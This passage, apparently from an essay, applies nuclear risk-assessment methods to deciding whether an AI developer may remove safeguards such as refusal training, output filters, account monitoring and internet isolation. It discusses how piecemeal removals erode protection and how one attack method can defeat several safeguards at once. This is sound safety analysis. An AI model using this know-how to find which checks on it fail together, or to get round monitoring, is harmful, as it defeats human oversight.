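After removing a safeguard, a developer has to monitor the ones that remain. The calculated risk of 0.0024 a year without the output filter depends on refusal training still failing one time in ten and account monitoring one time in five, and the developer can keep testing both. Waiting to see whether catastrophes become more frequent would be unacceptable, and it would also be useless because the model predicts only about one every 420 years.

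### Removals that expire

Nuclear plants can also take some safety equipment out of service for a limited time set by their technical specifications, for instance to repair one of two parallel systems. Plants that use risk calculations to extend this limit must also check what other equipment is out of service before each outage begins.

Airlines do something similar with a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. Any item that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own list, which may be stricter but not more lenient. An airliner with one of its two air-conditioning units out of order can often still fly, but may have to stay at a lower altitude. Most items also have a repair deadline,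 commonly 3, 10 or 120 days.

The airline therefore knows the conditions and the deadline before anything breaks, so a crew facing a delay doesn't have to invent them. An AI developer could prepare the same kind of list for filter outages and monitoring failures. The comparison doesn't help someone who wants to remove a safeguard permanently, because the list is only for items that the airline will repair.

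### Sorting equipment by importance

An NRC rule from 2004, 10 CFR 50.69, also uses importance measures directly. It lets a plant vary its quality requirements according to how much each piece of equipment matters for safety. Plants sort their equipment this way because they can't directly calculate the total risk under the changed requirements.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline for the rule, NEI 00-04, treats a component as a candidate for the high-significance group if its FV is above 0.005 or its RAW is above 2. For common-cause failures, the RAW cut-off is 20. The plant then combines this result with the older classification of equipment as "safety-related" or not, which gives four categories. Safety-related equipment of low significance no longer needs to meet certain special requirements for quality assurance, testing and qualification, although the plant must still have reasonable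 confidence that it will work. Equipment that is highly significant but not safety-related gets more attention than before.

The plant repeats the sorting with higher and lower probabilities of human error and common-cause failure, and with no equipment out for maintenance. It also recalculates the total risk with the failure rates of all the low-significance equipment raised together, typically by a factor of three to five. A panel then makes the final classification. Its members must include experts in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering, and they can place a component in the high-significance group for reasons the model doesn't cover.

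The AI example shows why the guideline uses both measures. In the temporary third path, isolation from the internet had an FV of about 0.004, just under the cut-off, but a RAW of about 5. A developer that looked only at FV would put isolation in the low group.

### Why the cut-offs don't decide a removal

The NRC's advisory committee, the ACRS, warned about such cut-offs in a letter of 11 February 2000, four years before the NRC adopted the rule. It gave an example from practice in which a component counted as highly significant if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW above 2, or if its FV alone was above 0.1, or if its RAW alone was above 100. Other plants used different numbers. Isolation in the AI example would be in the low group under these cut-offs and in the high group under the later guideline.

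The committee wrote that it was unknown how these choices related to CDF and LERF. It preferred direct calculation, but where that was impossible, it wanted the expert panel to know the method's limitations and see the results of sensitivity analyses and alternative approaches. It added that components that are unimportant individually can be important as a group. Instead of using importance measures, some plants identified the sets of equipment that would be enough to prevent an accident. The committee thought this approach might suit defence in depth.

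A fixed RAW cut-off can allow a much larger increase in risk at one plant than at another. Removing a component with a RAW of 2 doubles the risk, so the increase equals the baseline. This adds 0.00001 a year at a plant with a CDF of 0.00001, which is the most the NRC would normally consider, and five times as much at a plant with a CDF of 0.00005. Yet a component with a RAW just below 2 and a low FV could go into the low group at either plant. The NRC therefore advises that the cut-offs should depend on a plant's baseline risk and that the plant should show how they relate to the limits on risk increases.

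The sorting is still reasonable for its purpose because the component stays in place. If a component with an FV of 0.005 starts to fail three times as often, total risk rises by only 1%. Section 50.69 is therefore a precedent for looking after a less important safeguard less carefully, but not for switching one off.

### Can a good enough model replace defence in depth?

Nuclear engineers disagree about why defence in depth is a separate principle. Some, called structuralists, regard it as a requirement that applies whatever the calculated risk. Others, called rationalists, see it as compensation for uncertainty, so they think a plant should need less of it as its risk model improves.

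The structuralists' best argument is that a risk model can't measure what it leaves out. Removing a safeguard from a path that the model omits adds nothing to the calculated risk, as the isolation example showed. Analysts can add paths as they discover them, but this doesn't tell them how many remain. The NRC concedes that the size of an unanalysed contribution is difficult, perhaps impossible, to determine. It also notes that new safety issues have continued to emerge even though the industry is mature.

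The rationalists' best argument is that unknown dangers can justify any number of safeguards. Someone can always imagine an accident that one more barrier would stop, so the structuralist view gives no reason to stop adding barriers or to remove a useless one. Safeguards also use money and staff time that might prevent more harm elsewhere. In *Impediments to the Increased Use of Risk-Informed Regulation* (2000), the ACRS said that if defence in depth compensates for the gaps in risk models, plants need guidance on how many compensating measures are necessary and how good they have to be. It listed the lack of such guidance among the main technical obstacles to using risk calculations in regulation.

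The NRC's position combines parts of both views. Like the structuralists, it keeps defence in depth as a separate principle that applies even when the estimated risk is low. But it justifies this policy mainly by uncertainty, and it lets plants change how they achieve defence in depth. The 2018 guide acknowledges that a more permissive system could in theory let plants drop measures that did little to reduce risk, as long as the public remained adequately protected. The NRC chose instead to allow only small increases in risk.

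I think the structuralists are right about unforeseen failures and the rationalists about the need for a stopping point.

The disagreement matters less for AI at present because both views lead to the same advice. Risk models for AI systems are new and leave out a great deal, so a rationalist would also want several independent safeguards to compensate. The two views would lead to different advice only if the models had a long record of successful predictions, and even then the record would provide little evidence about kinds of failure that had never occurred.

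### The changes proposed in 2026

In July 2026, the NRC proposed a rule that would give risk calculations a larger role. The rule is part of the agency's response to Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. According to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, an article in the trade magazine *Power*, the 553-page rule contains 17 measures. Three of them concern how regulators use calculated risk.

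The first concerns which accidents a plant must prepare for. The NRC would sort events by how often they are likely to begin, using numerical thresholds set in separate guidance. According to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, plants would analyse the more frequent events with traditional cautious methods and rarer ones with realistic assumptions. Plants would not have to address the rarest events unless a regulation specifically covers them.

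Another proposed measure concerns section 50.59, which lets a plant make a change without the NRC's prior approval only if, among other conditions, the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. When the NRC rewrote that section in 1999, it did not let plants use risk models to show that a change meets this condition. Under the proposal they could use CDF and LERF, provided the model fully covers the change and the NRC has accepted the model in an earlier application. The change would still have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins.

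The NRC would also let plants propose risk-informed alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria such as temperature or pressure limits. A plant would no longer need to show special circumstances, as it does for an exemption, but it would have to show the same level of safety.

None of this is final, although the comment period closed on 31 August 2026. At the start of August, the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December. By 1 September, the date had moved to 26 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the agency's own schedule. The same schedule included a separate rule to rescind functions of the ACRS, the committee that wrote the two letters of 2000.

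Supporters argue that the present rules waste effort on matters of little importance. Announcing the proposal, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that it removes "unnecessary conservatism" and will speed up the safe deployment of reactors (NRC, 2026). The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. It also argues that risk models can reveal weaknesses that traditional analysis misses, and that using calculated risk would make decisions under section 50.59 more consistent.

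Even groups that favour new reactors have reservations. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance asked for 30 more days to comment because the rule was so long and important. In its later comment, Miranda McGuire urged the NRC to avoid contradicting its other proposed rules and to keep the guardrails that protect health and the environment. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists made a broader criticism when Trump signed the order along with others on nuclear power, arguing that they would compromise the NRC's independence and lead to a serious accident.

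A more specific concern with the proposal on section 50.59 is that the plant would run the model and judge whether the change preserves defence in depth, while benefiting from a favourable answer. The main outside check before the change took effect would be the NRC's acceptance of the model, given before anyone had used the model to justify that change.

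## Safeguards that fail together and removals that add up

In the running example, removing the output filter adds 0.0019 catastrophes a year, and removing account monitoring adds 0.0004. Removing both adds 0.0099, more than four times the 0.0023 a developer would get by adding the two figures. Refusal training would be the only safeguard left against misuse, which would then cause 10 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 catastrophes a year. Including theft, the total would be 0.0104, or about one catastrophe every 96 years.

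The sum is too low because each separate calculation assumes that the other safeguard is still working. The filter's figure of 0.0019 relies on monitoring to stop four out of five of the attempts that the filter no longer blocks. Without monitoring, nothing stops those four. The same thing happens with every combination of safeguards on the misuse path:

| Safeguards removed | Sum of the separate increases, per year | Actual increase, per year |
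|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and monitoring | 0.0013 | 0.0049 |
| Filter and monitoring | 0.0023 | 0.0099 |
| Refusal training and filter | 0.0028 | 0.0199 |
| All three | 0.0032 | 0.0999 |

With all three gone, the increase is 31 times what the sum predicts.

Safeguards on different paths don't have this effect. In the temporary third path, removing isolation from the internet added about 0.0020 a year. Removing the filter adds another 0.0019, regardless of which safeguard is removed first. No minimal cut set contains both failures, so removing one safeguard doesn't change how much the other reduces the risk.

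Adding up the risks of separate removals can also overstate their combined risk. Account monitoring fails if the software misses a pattern or if staff ignore the alert, so removing either the software or the staff disables monitoring and adds 0.0004 a year. Removing both also adds 0.0004, rather than the sum of 0.0008. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, gives the general rule that failures under the same OR gate have the same RAW as a group as they have individually. A developer that has already removed the software could therefore correctly show that removing the staff adds no risk.

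### How small removals strip a path

A board could accidentally approve the last row of the table, which no sensible board would approve knowingly. Suppose separate teams are responsible for refusal training, the filter and monitoring. Each team proposes to drop its own safeguard and compares the result with the same baseline. The board receives three correct calculations, none showing an increase above 0.0019, and approves all three proposals.

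The analyst can prevent this by updating the model after every approval. The increases then add up to the total, because each is measured from the risk after the previous removal. If monitoring goes first, it adds 0.0004 and the filter then adds 0.0095. If the filter goes first, it adds 0.0019 and monitoring then adds 0.0080. The total is 0.0099 in either order, but removing either safeguard adds much less risk when it goes first than when it goes second.

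Updating the risk model isn't enough if the developer judges each change only by its own size. Suppose the developer allows any change that adds no more than 0.0001 a year to the risk. It couldn't drop monitoring all at once under this rule, but it could cut the monitoring team four times, raising the probability that monitoring fails from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1, because each cut adds only 0.0001.

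A percentage limit is worse than a fixed one because the permitted increase grows with the risk. If each change may raise the current total risk by up to 20%, 17 changes are enough to remove both monitoring and the filter, compared with 99 under the fixed limit of 0.0001.

The remedy is to set a limit on the combined increase since a fixed starting point. This is why the NRC wants to see the effect of earlier changes when a plant proposes a new one. An AI developer could keep a register that contains:

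- the model and the risk estimate at the last date when someone deliberately approved the total;
- every removal, weakening, replacement or narrowing since then, including staff cuts and exemptions for particular customers;
- the total risk with all of these changes in the model at once.

Suppose the developer limits the combined increase to 0.0005 a year. It can drop monitoring, which uses 0.0004 of that, and then let the filter's failure probability rise from 0.05 to at most 0.06. Without monitoring, any later change in the filter's failure probability affects the risk five times as much as it would have before.

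The starting point matters as much as the limit, because if the company resets it every year, the register only slows the build-up of risk. Resetting the starting point should therefore require the same approval as accepting the whole accumulated increase in one step.

### The exchange of 1998

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1990s, when plants began using importance measures to relax requirements on many components at once. Cheok, Parry and Sherry warned in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* (*Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, 1998) that there is no simple relationship between the importance of single components and the importance of a group. Some common measures therefore do not realistically show how total risk changes when failure probabilities change.

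According to Borgonovo, they handled this by grouping every failure that a change affects, assuming they have all happened, and solving the model again. RAW and FV both work for groups in this way, although a group's RAW needs a new run of the model. Birnbaum importance has no meaningful version for groups, because it describes a change in one probability while the others stay the same.

William Vesely, who helped introduce RAW in 1983, replied in the same volume with "supplemental viewpoints". According to Borgonovo, Vesely interpreted a component's RAW as the importance of an existing condition, such as the component being down. On this reading, an exact calculation has to set the component's failure probability to 1 and also adjust everything else in the model that depends on that condition. Cheok, Parry and Sherry answered in *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance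 measures'* (1998).

Under Vesely's reading, an analyst modelling an AI safeguard has to specify whether it failed or was removed. If a filter fails during an attack, that is a reason to suspect that refusal training failed too, because the same trick may have defeated both. A developer's decision to switch the filter off provides no such evidence. The model's results can therefore differ between the two cases, and evaluating a removal proposal requires the result for a filter that has been switched off.

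The NRC's own guidance similarly warned that risk rankings apply to individual contributions and "not to combinations or sets of contributors" (appendix to Regulatory Guide 1.174, quoted in *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model*, 2008).

### A measure that adds

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed a measure that does add up. The differential importance measure (DIM) is the share of a small change in risk that comes from one element:

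DIM = (slope for this element × its change) / (sum of slope × change for all elements)

The slope is the element's Birnbaum importance. Every element's DIM has the same denominator, so the DIM of a group is the sum of its members' DIMs, and the DIMs of all elements add up to 1.

Suppose the failure probabilities of all three safeguards in the example rise by 0.001, perhaps because of a slightly worse software release. The slopes are 0.001 for refusal training, 0.002 for the filter and 0.0005 for monitoring, so the DIMs are 29%, 57% and 14%. Without running the model again, the analyst can add the last two to find that the filter and monitoring together account for 71% of the change. The slopes give a total increase of 0.0000035 a year, and the exact increase is only 1% higher.

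The result depends on the kind of change the analyst assumes. If each failure probability rises by the same percentage instead of the same amount, every safeguard has a DIM of one third. Borgonovo shows that DIM then ranks elements in the same order as FV, which is also equal for the three safeguards. When the probabilities change by the same amount, DIM ranks elements in the same order as Birnbaum importance.

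DIM is much less useful for removals. Removing the filter and monitoring changes their failure probabilities by 0.95 and 0.8, and the formula gives DIMs of 83% and 17%. These add up to 100% of the naive sum, 0.0023, and leave out the other 0.0076. DIMs add up because the formula treats risk as linear in all the probabilities together, which works only close to their present values.

Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, calculate what is missing. They add an interaction term for each combination of elements that changes together. For the filter and monitoring, it is the frequency of everything else on the path multiplied by both changes:

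10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.0076 a year

The increase of 0.0099 therefore consists of 0.0019 from the filter alone, 0.0004 from monitoring alone and 0.0076 from losing both. This breakdown is exact for changes of any size. The filter and isolation share no cut set, so their interaction term is zero and the effects of removing them add up.

For small changes, the interaction can be negligible. If the filter's failure probability rises from 0.05 to 0.06 and monitoring's from 0.2 to 0.25, the interaction is a tenth of the total increase. Borgonovo and Smith suggest finding the size of change at which interactions start to matter and using simpler methods for smaller changes. In a risk model that NASA used for planning a lunar mission, they found that ignoring interactions could lead managers to focus on the wrong components.

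Their method also shows how much of the increase in risk from a package of removals the developer would avoid by keeping one of the safeguards. In the example, keeping monitoring would avoid 0.0080 of the 0.0099 increase, although removing monitoring alone adds only 0.0004. A board should see this figure for every safeguard in the package.

The calculation takes only 2n + 2 runs of the model for n elements, which makes it a useful shortcut when a reactor model has hundreds of them. An AI developer with eight safeguards has only 256 possible combinations, including the one that keeps them all. A computer can calculate the risk for each, so the developer hardly needs the shortcut.

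### Choosing what to keep

The ACRS thought Top Event Prevention Analysis might suit defence in depth. The method selects a set of safeguards that is sufficient to prevent the top event, instead of ranking safeguards one by one. An operator can base its safety case on this set and ask for relief from burdensome requirements on everything else (Youngblood, 1998, *Applying risk models to formulation of safety cases*).

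The analyst first chooses a level of prevention, which is the number of failures in each minimal cut set that the operator must guard against. At level two, for instance, at least two unlikely failures must occur after an initiating event before the core is damaged. For each cut set, the analyst lists the combinations of safeguards that meet the chosen level. Combining these lists gives the smallest sets of safeguards that meet the level for every cut set, and the operator needs to choose only one of these sets.

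In the AI example, the misuse path has three safeguards: refusal training, the filter and monitoring. Any two of them meet level two, so the developer may drop one but never two, however small the calculated increases are.

The theft path can't meet level two if the security of the model weights is its only safeguard. The developer would have to add another safeguard on that path or accept level one.

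The analyst then tests the chosen set by assuming that every safeguard outside it fails at the same time. If the failures are independent, the total risk is lowest when the developer keeps refusal training and the filter. The test suits cumulative removals because the analyst never relies on a safeguard outside the set.

Blanchard and Youngblood, in *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, compared this approach with importance measures on a pressurised water reactor. They wanted to know which of about 50 groups of electrical components inside the containment need to withstand the harsh conditions after an accident.

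The analysts selected the 13 groups with an FV above 0.005. When they assumed that these would survive and all the others would fail on exposure, the core damage frequency was several times higher than in the original model. RAW could not help them select groups because they had already set the probability of every failure on exposure to 1, which makes RAW equal to 1. A prevention set with 17 groups kept the core damage frequency within 10% of the original.

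Protecting 17 groups should be safer than protecting 13, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Blanchard and Youngblood acknowledge that a lower FV cut-off might have been necessary. But the analysts could not tell from the usual cut-off that 13 groups were too few. They found out only when they calculated the effect of losing all the other groups together.

Blanchard, Youngblood and Diaconesea (2024) also applied the method to deliberate attack. *Multiattribute Risk Analysis Techniques in a Cyber Security Application* models an imaginary nuclear plant where a cyberattack could make circuit breakers open or close at the wrong time. Because they considered it problematic to assign probabilities to attacks, they assumed that every unprotected breaker would do so. This increased the number of cut sets from 36,000 to 7.5 million. From 451 possible breaker failures, they selected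 149 to protect against severe accidents at level two.

An AI developer might like this approach because it doesn't require an estimate of how often attackers will succeed. However, it counts weak and strong safeguards equally. Researchers have tried to correct this by including the difficulty of an attack, but *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) reports that they still had no working measure of difficulty. A developer using the method should therefore set a minimum standard that a safeguard must meet before it counts.

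Counting safeguards also fails if two of them share a weakness. Refusal training and the filter nominally satisfy level two, but a single method that defeats both would leave the developer with no protection.

### When one method defeats two safeguards

Suppose that 2% of attempts use a method that defeats both refusal training and the filter. The other 98% face the same failure probabilities as before. An attempt now gets past both safeguards with probability

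0.98 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0249

instead of 0.005. The frequency of catastrophes from misuse is:

- with every safeguard in place, 10 × 0.0249 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.000498 a year;
- without monitoring, 10 × 0.0249 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.00249 a year.

Removing monitoring therefore adds about 0.0020 a year, compared with 0.0004 when failures were independent.

The calculation for the filter changes much less. Without the filter, an attempt has to get past refusal training, which now fails with probability 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.118. Misuse then causes 10 × 0.118 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00236 catastrophes a year, an increase of about 0.0019. Monitoring is now the most valuable of the three safeguards, although it had looked like the most dispensable.

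Monitoring's lead over the filter is narrow and disappears if the shared method accounts for less than about 1.8% of attempts. The increase in monitoring's own value is less sensitive to that share. Even at 1%, removing monitoring adds 0.0012 a year, three times the original figure, because monitoring is the only safeguard left against the shared method.

The effect of a shared method depends on which safeguards it defeats, and on whether the measured failure probabilities already include it:

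| Assumption | Baseline risk, per year | Increase without refusal training | Increase without filter | Increase without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
| 2% of attempts defeat refusal training and filter | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
| The same, but overall failure probabilities stay at 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 |
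| 2% of attempts defeat all three | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |

In the third row, monitoring is still the most valuable safeguard, even though the overall failure probabilities of refusal training and the filter are the same as in the first row. The reversal therefore doesn't require the higher overall failure probabilities that the shared method causes in the second row. A developer that tests each safeguard separately would get 0.1 and 0.05 in both the first and third rows, and couldn't tell which of them describes its system.

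The last row is more worrying. If the method defeats all three safeguards, the increases are the same as under independence, but the baseline risk is five times as high. Removing any one safeguard doesn't change the risk from the shared method, so an analyst who reported only the increases would miss the main danger.

### Modelling shared causes

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for this. Suppose two identical components each fail with probability Q. The model assigns a fraction β of that probability to causes that disable both, and treats the rest as independent. The probability that both fail is

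β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)²

If Q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the probability that both components fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of about 11. A third identical component would hardly help, because the shared causes disable it too. The probability that all the components fail stays above 0.001 however many the operator installs.

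The model fits AI safeguards less well because they are rarely identical. In the third row of the table, the shared method accounts for a fifth of refusal training's failures and two fifths of the filter's, so no single β describes both. Adding the shared method to the fault tree as a separate event is clearer. This creates a new minimal cut set in which an attempt uses the shared method and monitoring fails. Its frequency is 10 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0004 a year, which is most of the risk from misuse.

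Assuming that safeguards fail independently can make an accident seem far less likely than it is, as happened in nuclear power. K. N. Fleming, in the NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003), recalls that engineers once considered severe core damage negligibly unlikely because it seemed to require several independent systems and barriers to fail. The *Reactor Safety Study* found that such damage was much more frequent than this reasoning suggested. Events such as the fire at the Browns Ferry plant, where burning cables disabled several systems at once, supported the finding.

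### How the NRC treats shared faults in software

Software makes the problem harder because copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides its reviews of digital control systems, redundant parts may be vulnerable to common-cause failure if they have identical designs, run the same software, or depend on one another in ways nobody has identified. The NRC accepts that ordinary design analysis can't predict how likely such failures are, so it asks what would happen if one occurred.

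The plant can rule out a shared fault by showing that the parts are diverse, meaning they use different technologies or logic. Even diverse parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could disable the safety function, or engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all.

Testing is another option, but only for very simple systems, because the plant has to test every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program's logic. Nobody could do this for a language model, which accepts any text as input.

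If a shared fault remains possible, the plant's operator can calculate how much it matters by setting the fault's probability to 1. The NRC regards the fault as not risk-significant if the resulting increases in core damage frequency and large early release frequency both fall in the lowest band of Regulatory Guide 1.174. If the fault is significant and other measures against it are inadequate, the operator must provide a diverse backup. The backup may be a manual control, as long as people can use it in time and the same fault is unlikely to disable it.

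An AI developer can run the same test by setting the failure probabilities of both refusal training and the filter to 1. The risk from misuse becomes 10 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, an increase of 0.0199. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, but it is so far above any plausible limit that the developer would need a diverse backup. In the example, that backup is account monitoring, the safeguard whose removal increased risk the least in the original table.

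### Where AI safeguards may share a cause

The NRC's criteria for software suggest where to look for shared weaknesses. The developer may have built the filter from the same base model as the model it guards. Both would then have learned from the same data and could fail to recognise the same dangerous request. A filter from another supplier may be no better if it was built from the same publicly available base model.

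Shared requirements can have the same effect. If refusal training and the filter both follow one written list of dangerous subjects, a subject missing from the list gets past both. Training both safeguards on the same example attacks creates the same problem. If the monitoring software also uses the same model or list, it has the same gaps, and the last row of the table is closer to the truth.

Safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same person or supplier. One administrator may be able to exempt a customer from both filtering and monitoring. A contractor that sets up isolated test environments for several developers can repeat the same wrong setting at each one. The developers' containment measures would look independent because the companies are unrelated, but they would all fail for the same reason.

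These are reasons to suspect a shared cause, but they don't show how large its effect is. The developer can learn more by testing the safeguards together. Suppose it makes 1,000 test attempts and 100 get past refusal training. If failures are independent, about 5 of those 100 should also get past the filter. In the third row of the table, about 22 would. The filter's failure probability is still 0.05 over all attempts, but it is 0.22 for those that get past refusal training, so 0.22 is the figure to use when the filter comes after refusal training in the model.

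Even a joint test covers only the methods that the testers thought of. Monitoring may stop an attempt that uses a method no tester tried, if it uses different information, such as behaviour across many conversations, and different people run it. The developer should therefore calculate the effect of removing monitoring both with and without a shared weakness in the other two safeguards, and should not approve the removal based only on the figure that assumes no shared weakness.

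## How far to trust a calculated difference in risk

In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, Miller (2018) says it is a common mistake to trust the difference between two risk totals on the grounds that the same errors are in both and should cancel. Many risk analysts trust the difference for this reason, though few would defend a total like 0.0005 catastrophes a year as accurate. Miller is a safety consultant who worked with such models for ten years before giving them up.

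Subtracting one risk estimate from the other cancels only some of the model's errors. Total risk is a × p + b, where p is the probability that the safeguard fails, so removing the safeguard adds a × (1 − p). Errors in b, the risk from every path the safeguard doesn't affect, cancel in the subtraction, but errors in a remain. The value of a depends on the number of attempts, the failure probabilities of the remaining safeguards, and the chance that a successful attempt ends in catastrophe.

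The table shows the true figures for account monitoring if one of the developer's assumptions is wrong.

| What is wrong | True baseline, per year | True increase without monitoring, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Theft is ten times as frequent | 0.0041 | 0.0004 |
| Monitoring fails twice as often | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Refusal training and the filter each fail three times as often | 0.0013 | 0.0036 |

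If the developer is wrong about theft, the common defence holds, because the calculated increase in risk is still exactly right even though the baseline is off by a factor of eight.

In the last row, the increase is 10 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0036 a year, nine times the first figure, although nothing about monitoring has changed. The baseline is off by a factor of only 2.6, so here the difference is less reliable than the total. This happens because the increase is itself an absolute estimate, which depends on how many attempts get past everything else.

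Zhu gives an example in which the gap is much wider. A system fails if component 3 fails, if component 4 fails, or if components 1 and 2 both fail. The owner wants to inspect component 2 less often, which would make it fail four times as often. In the full model, this adds 3 in a million to a failure probability of about 0.014. If the analyst leaves out component 1, the backup for component 2, the calculated baseline is only 7% too high, but the calculated increase is 3 in a thousand, which is a thousand times too large. The same model still gives the right increase for inspecting component 3 less often, because component 1 does not back up component 3. A roughly correct total therefore doesn't show that a model can be trusted for a particular change.

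In Miller's example, a company compares two ways of reducing a risk. Option A leaves a risk of 5 ± 1 and option B a risk of 4 ± 1, so the difference could be anything from −1 to 3, and the company might choose the worse option. If both figures are ten times too large for the same reason, the difference is also ten times too large. Miller's conclusion that a comparison must be less accurate than the totals is too sweeping for the removal of a safeguard, because both totals describe the same system and errors in b cancel. But if a is wrong by some factor, the increase is wrong by the same factor.

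Removing monitoring makes successful misuse five times as frequent in both the first and last rows of the table. This ratio is more robust than the other statements about monitoring because, if the safeguards fail independently, it depends only on monitoring's own failure probability, which the developer can estimate by testing monitoring directly. But a board can't tell from the ratio how many catastrophes to expect.

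### Three kinds of uncertainty

Nuclear analysts distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a risk model. Parameter uncertainty concerns its inputs, such as the filter's failure probability of 0.05. Model uncertainty concerns its structure, such as whether two safeguards fail independently. Completeness uncertainty concerns what it leaves out. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) instead divides errors into those of theory, model and calculation, which has the advantage of including arithmetic mistakes.

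Analysts usually handle parameter uncertainty by simulation. They give each input a probability distribution instead of a single value, then calculate the risk thousands of times, drawing a new value for every input each time. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that each of the four numbers in monitoring's slope is within a factor of three of its estimate. If the errors are independent and lognormal (as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low), the increase in risk from removing monitoring has a 95% range of about 0.00004 to 0.0036 a year. The mean is about 0.00075, nearly twice the 0.0004 calculated from the single estimates, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. The mean is the right figure for a developer that wants the expected number of extra catastrophes.

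The analyst may have to do extra work to get this range. Zhu noted in 2004 that most PRA software calculated the uncertainty of the baseline risk but not of a change in risk.

The same simulation shows how certain a ranking is. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* notes that when the inputs are uncertain, a component has only some probability of belonging to the low-significance group. The analyst can find that probability by counting how often the simulation places the component there. In the AI example, if the failure probabilities are uncertain by a factor of three, there is a 96% chance that removing the filter adds more risk than removing monitoring. The chance that removing the filter also adds more risk than removing refusal training is only about 81%. These rankings are much more certain than the sizes of the increases,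 but they still depend on the assumption that failures are independent.

Model uncertainty is harder to simulate. Zhu describes building several models, weighting each by how much the experts believe it, and averaging the results. Analysts did this for earthquakes at a US plant, using eight curves weighted from 0.342 down to 0.023. An AI developer could do the same with two models, one in which safeguards fail independently and one in which a method defeats both refusal training and the filter in 2% of attempts. Removing monitoring adds 0.0004 a year to the risk in the first model and 0.0020 in the second, so equal weights give an increase of 0.0012.

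According to Zhu, Vicki Bier and Corwin Atwood objected that people usually can't draw up a complete list of mutually exclusive models. The average also hides the disagreement between the models. A board would learn more from seeing 0.0004 and 0.0020 side by side, with an explanation of what would have to be true for each to be correct.

### Accidents that the model leaves out

Nobody can put a range on completeness uncertainty in this way, because the model contains nothing to vary for the risks it omits. But experience suggests that omissions can be large. Most reactor models have covered only operation at full power. According to Zhu, one US plant's model also covered other operating states, and these accounted for 37% of the core damage frequency, mainly from refuelling and cold shutdown. Zhu also cites K. N. Fleming's finding that existing models left out up to 20% of the events in an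 NRC programme that studies near-accidents.

When a risk model is incomplete, the error in the calculated increase in risk from removing a safeguard depends on what is missing. If the model omits a path that the safeguard doesn't affect, the error cancels in the subtraction. If it omits a backup, as in Zhu's example, the calculated increase is too high. If it omits an accident that the safeguard would have stopped, the calculated increase is too low, and it is zero if the safeguard stops only accidents that the model omits.

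This puts general-purpose safeguards at a disadvantage. Suppose an output filter detects instructions for one type of weapon. The analyst built the misuse path with that weapon in mind, so the model counts nearly all of the filter's benefit. An experienced employee who reads suspicious conversations might also notice a plot nobody had thought of, but the model doesn't count that benefit. Isolation from the internet contains harmful actions that the analyst can't describe in advance, and the model leaves that out too. A comparison based on the model will therefore tend to favour keeping the narrow safeguard and dropping the broad one.

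Reactors had some protection against this problem. In *Use of risk measures in design and licensing of future reactors*, Jamali (2010) notes that existing plants had to meet fixed engineering requirements before anyone built a risk model of them, and that these requirements gave them a margin against "unknown unknowns". Jamali thought the danger was greater for new designs, where the risk model can influence the design from the start. AI systems are closer to the new designs, since their developers have no comparable set of older requirements.

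### How cautious assumptions hide a safeguard's value

When analysts lack data, they often choose a pessimistic number to be safe. This is sensible if they only need to know whether the total risk is low enough, but it can be incautious if they need to know how much a safeguard contributes.

Suppose the analyst has no data on how the monitoring staff respond to alerts and assumes, pessimistically, that they ignore every one. Monitoring then fails every time, and the baseline risk rises from 0.0005 to 0.0009 a year. This makes the assessment look stricter, but removing monitoring now adds no calculated risk because the baseline already includes its failure. If the analyst instead raises monitoring's failure probability only from 0.2 to 0.6, the calculated increase halves to 0.0002.

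Pessimism about the remaining safeguards has the opposite effect. If the analyst overstates how often refusal training fails, monitoring looks more valuable than it is, and the developer is less likely to remove it by mistake. Whether an assumption is cautious therefore depends on the decision, and an analyst who reuses a model built for a different decision has to recheck each pessimistic figure.

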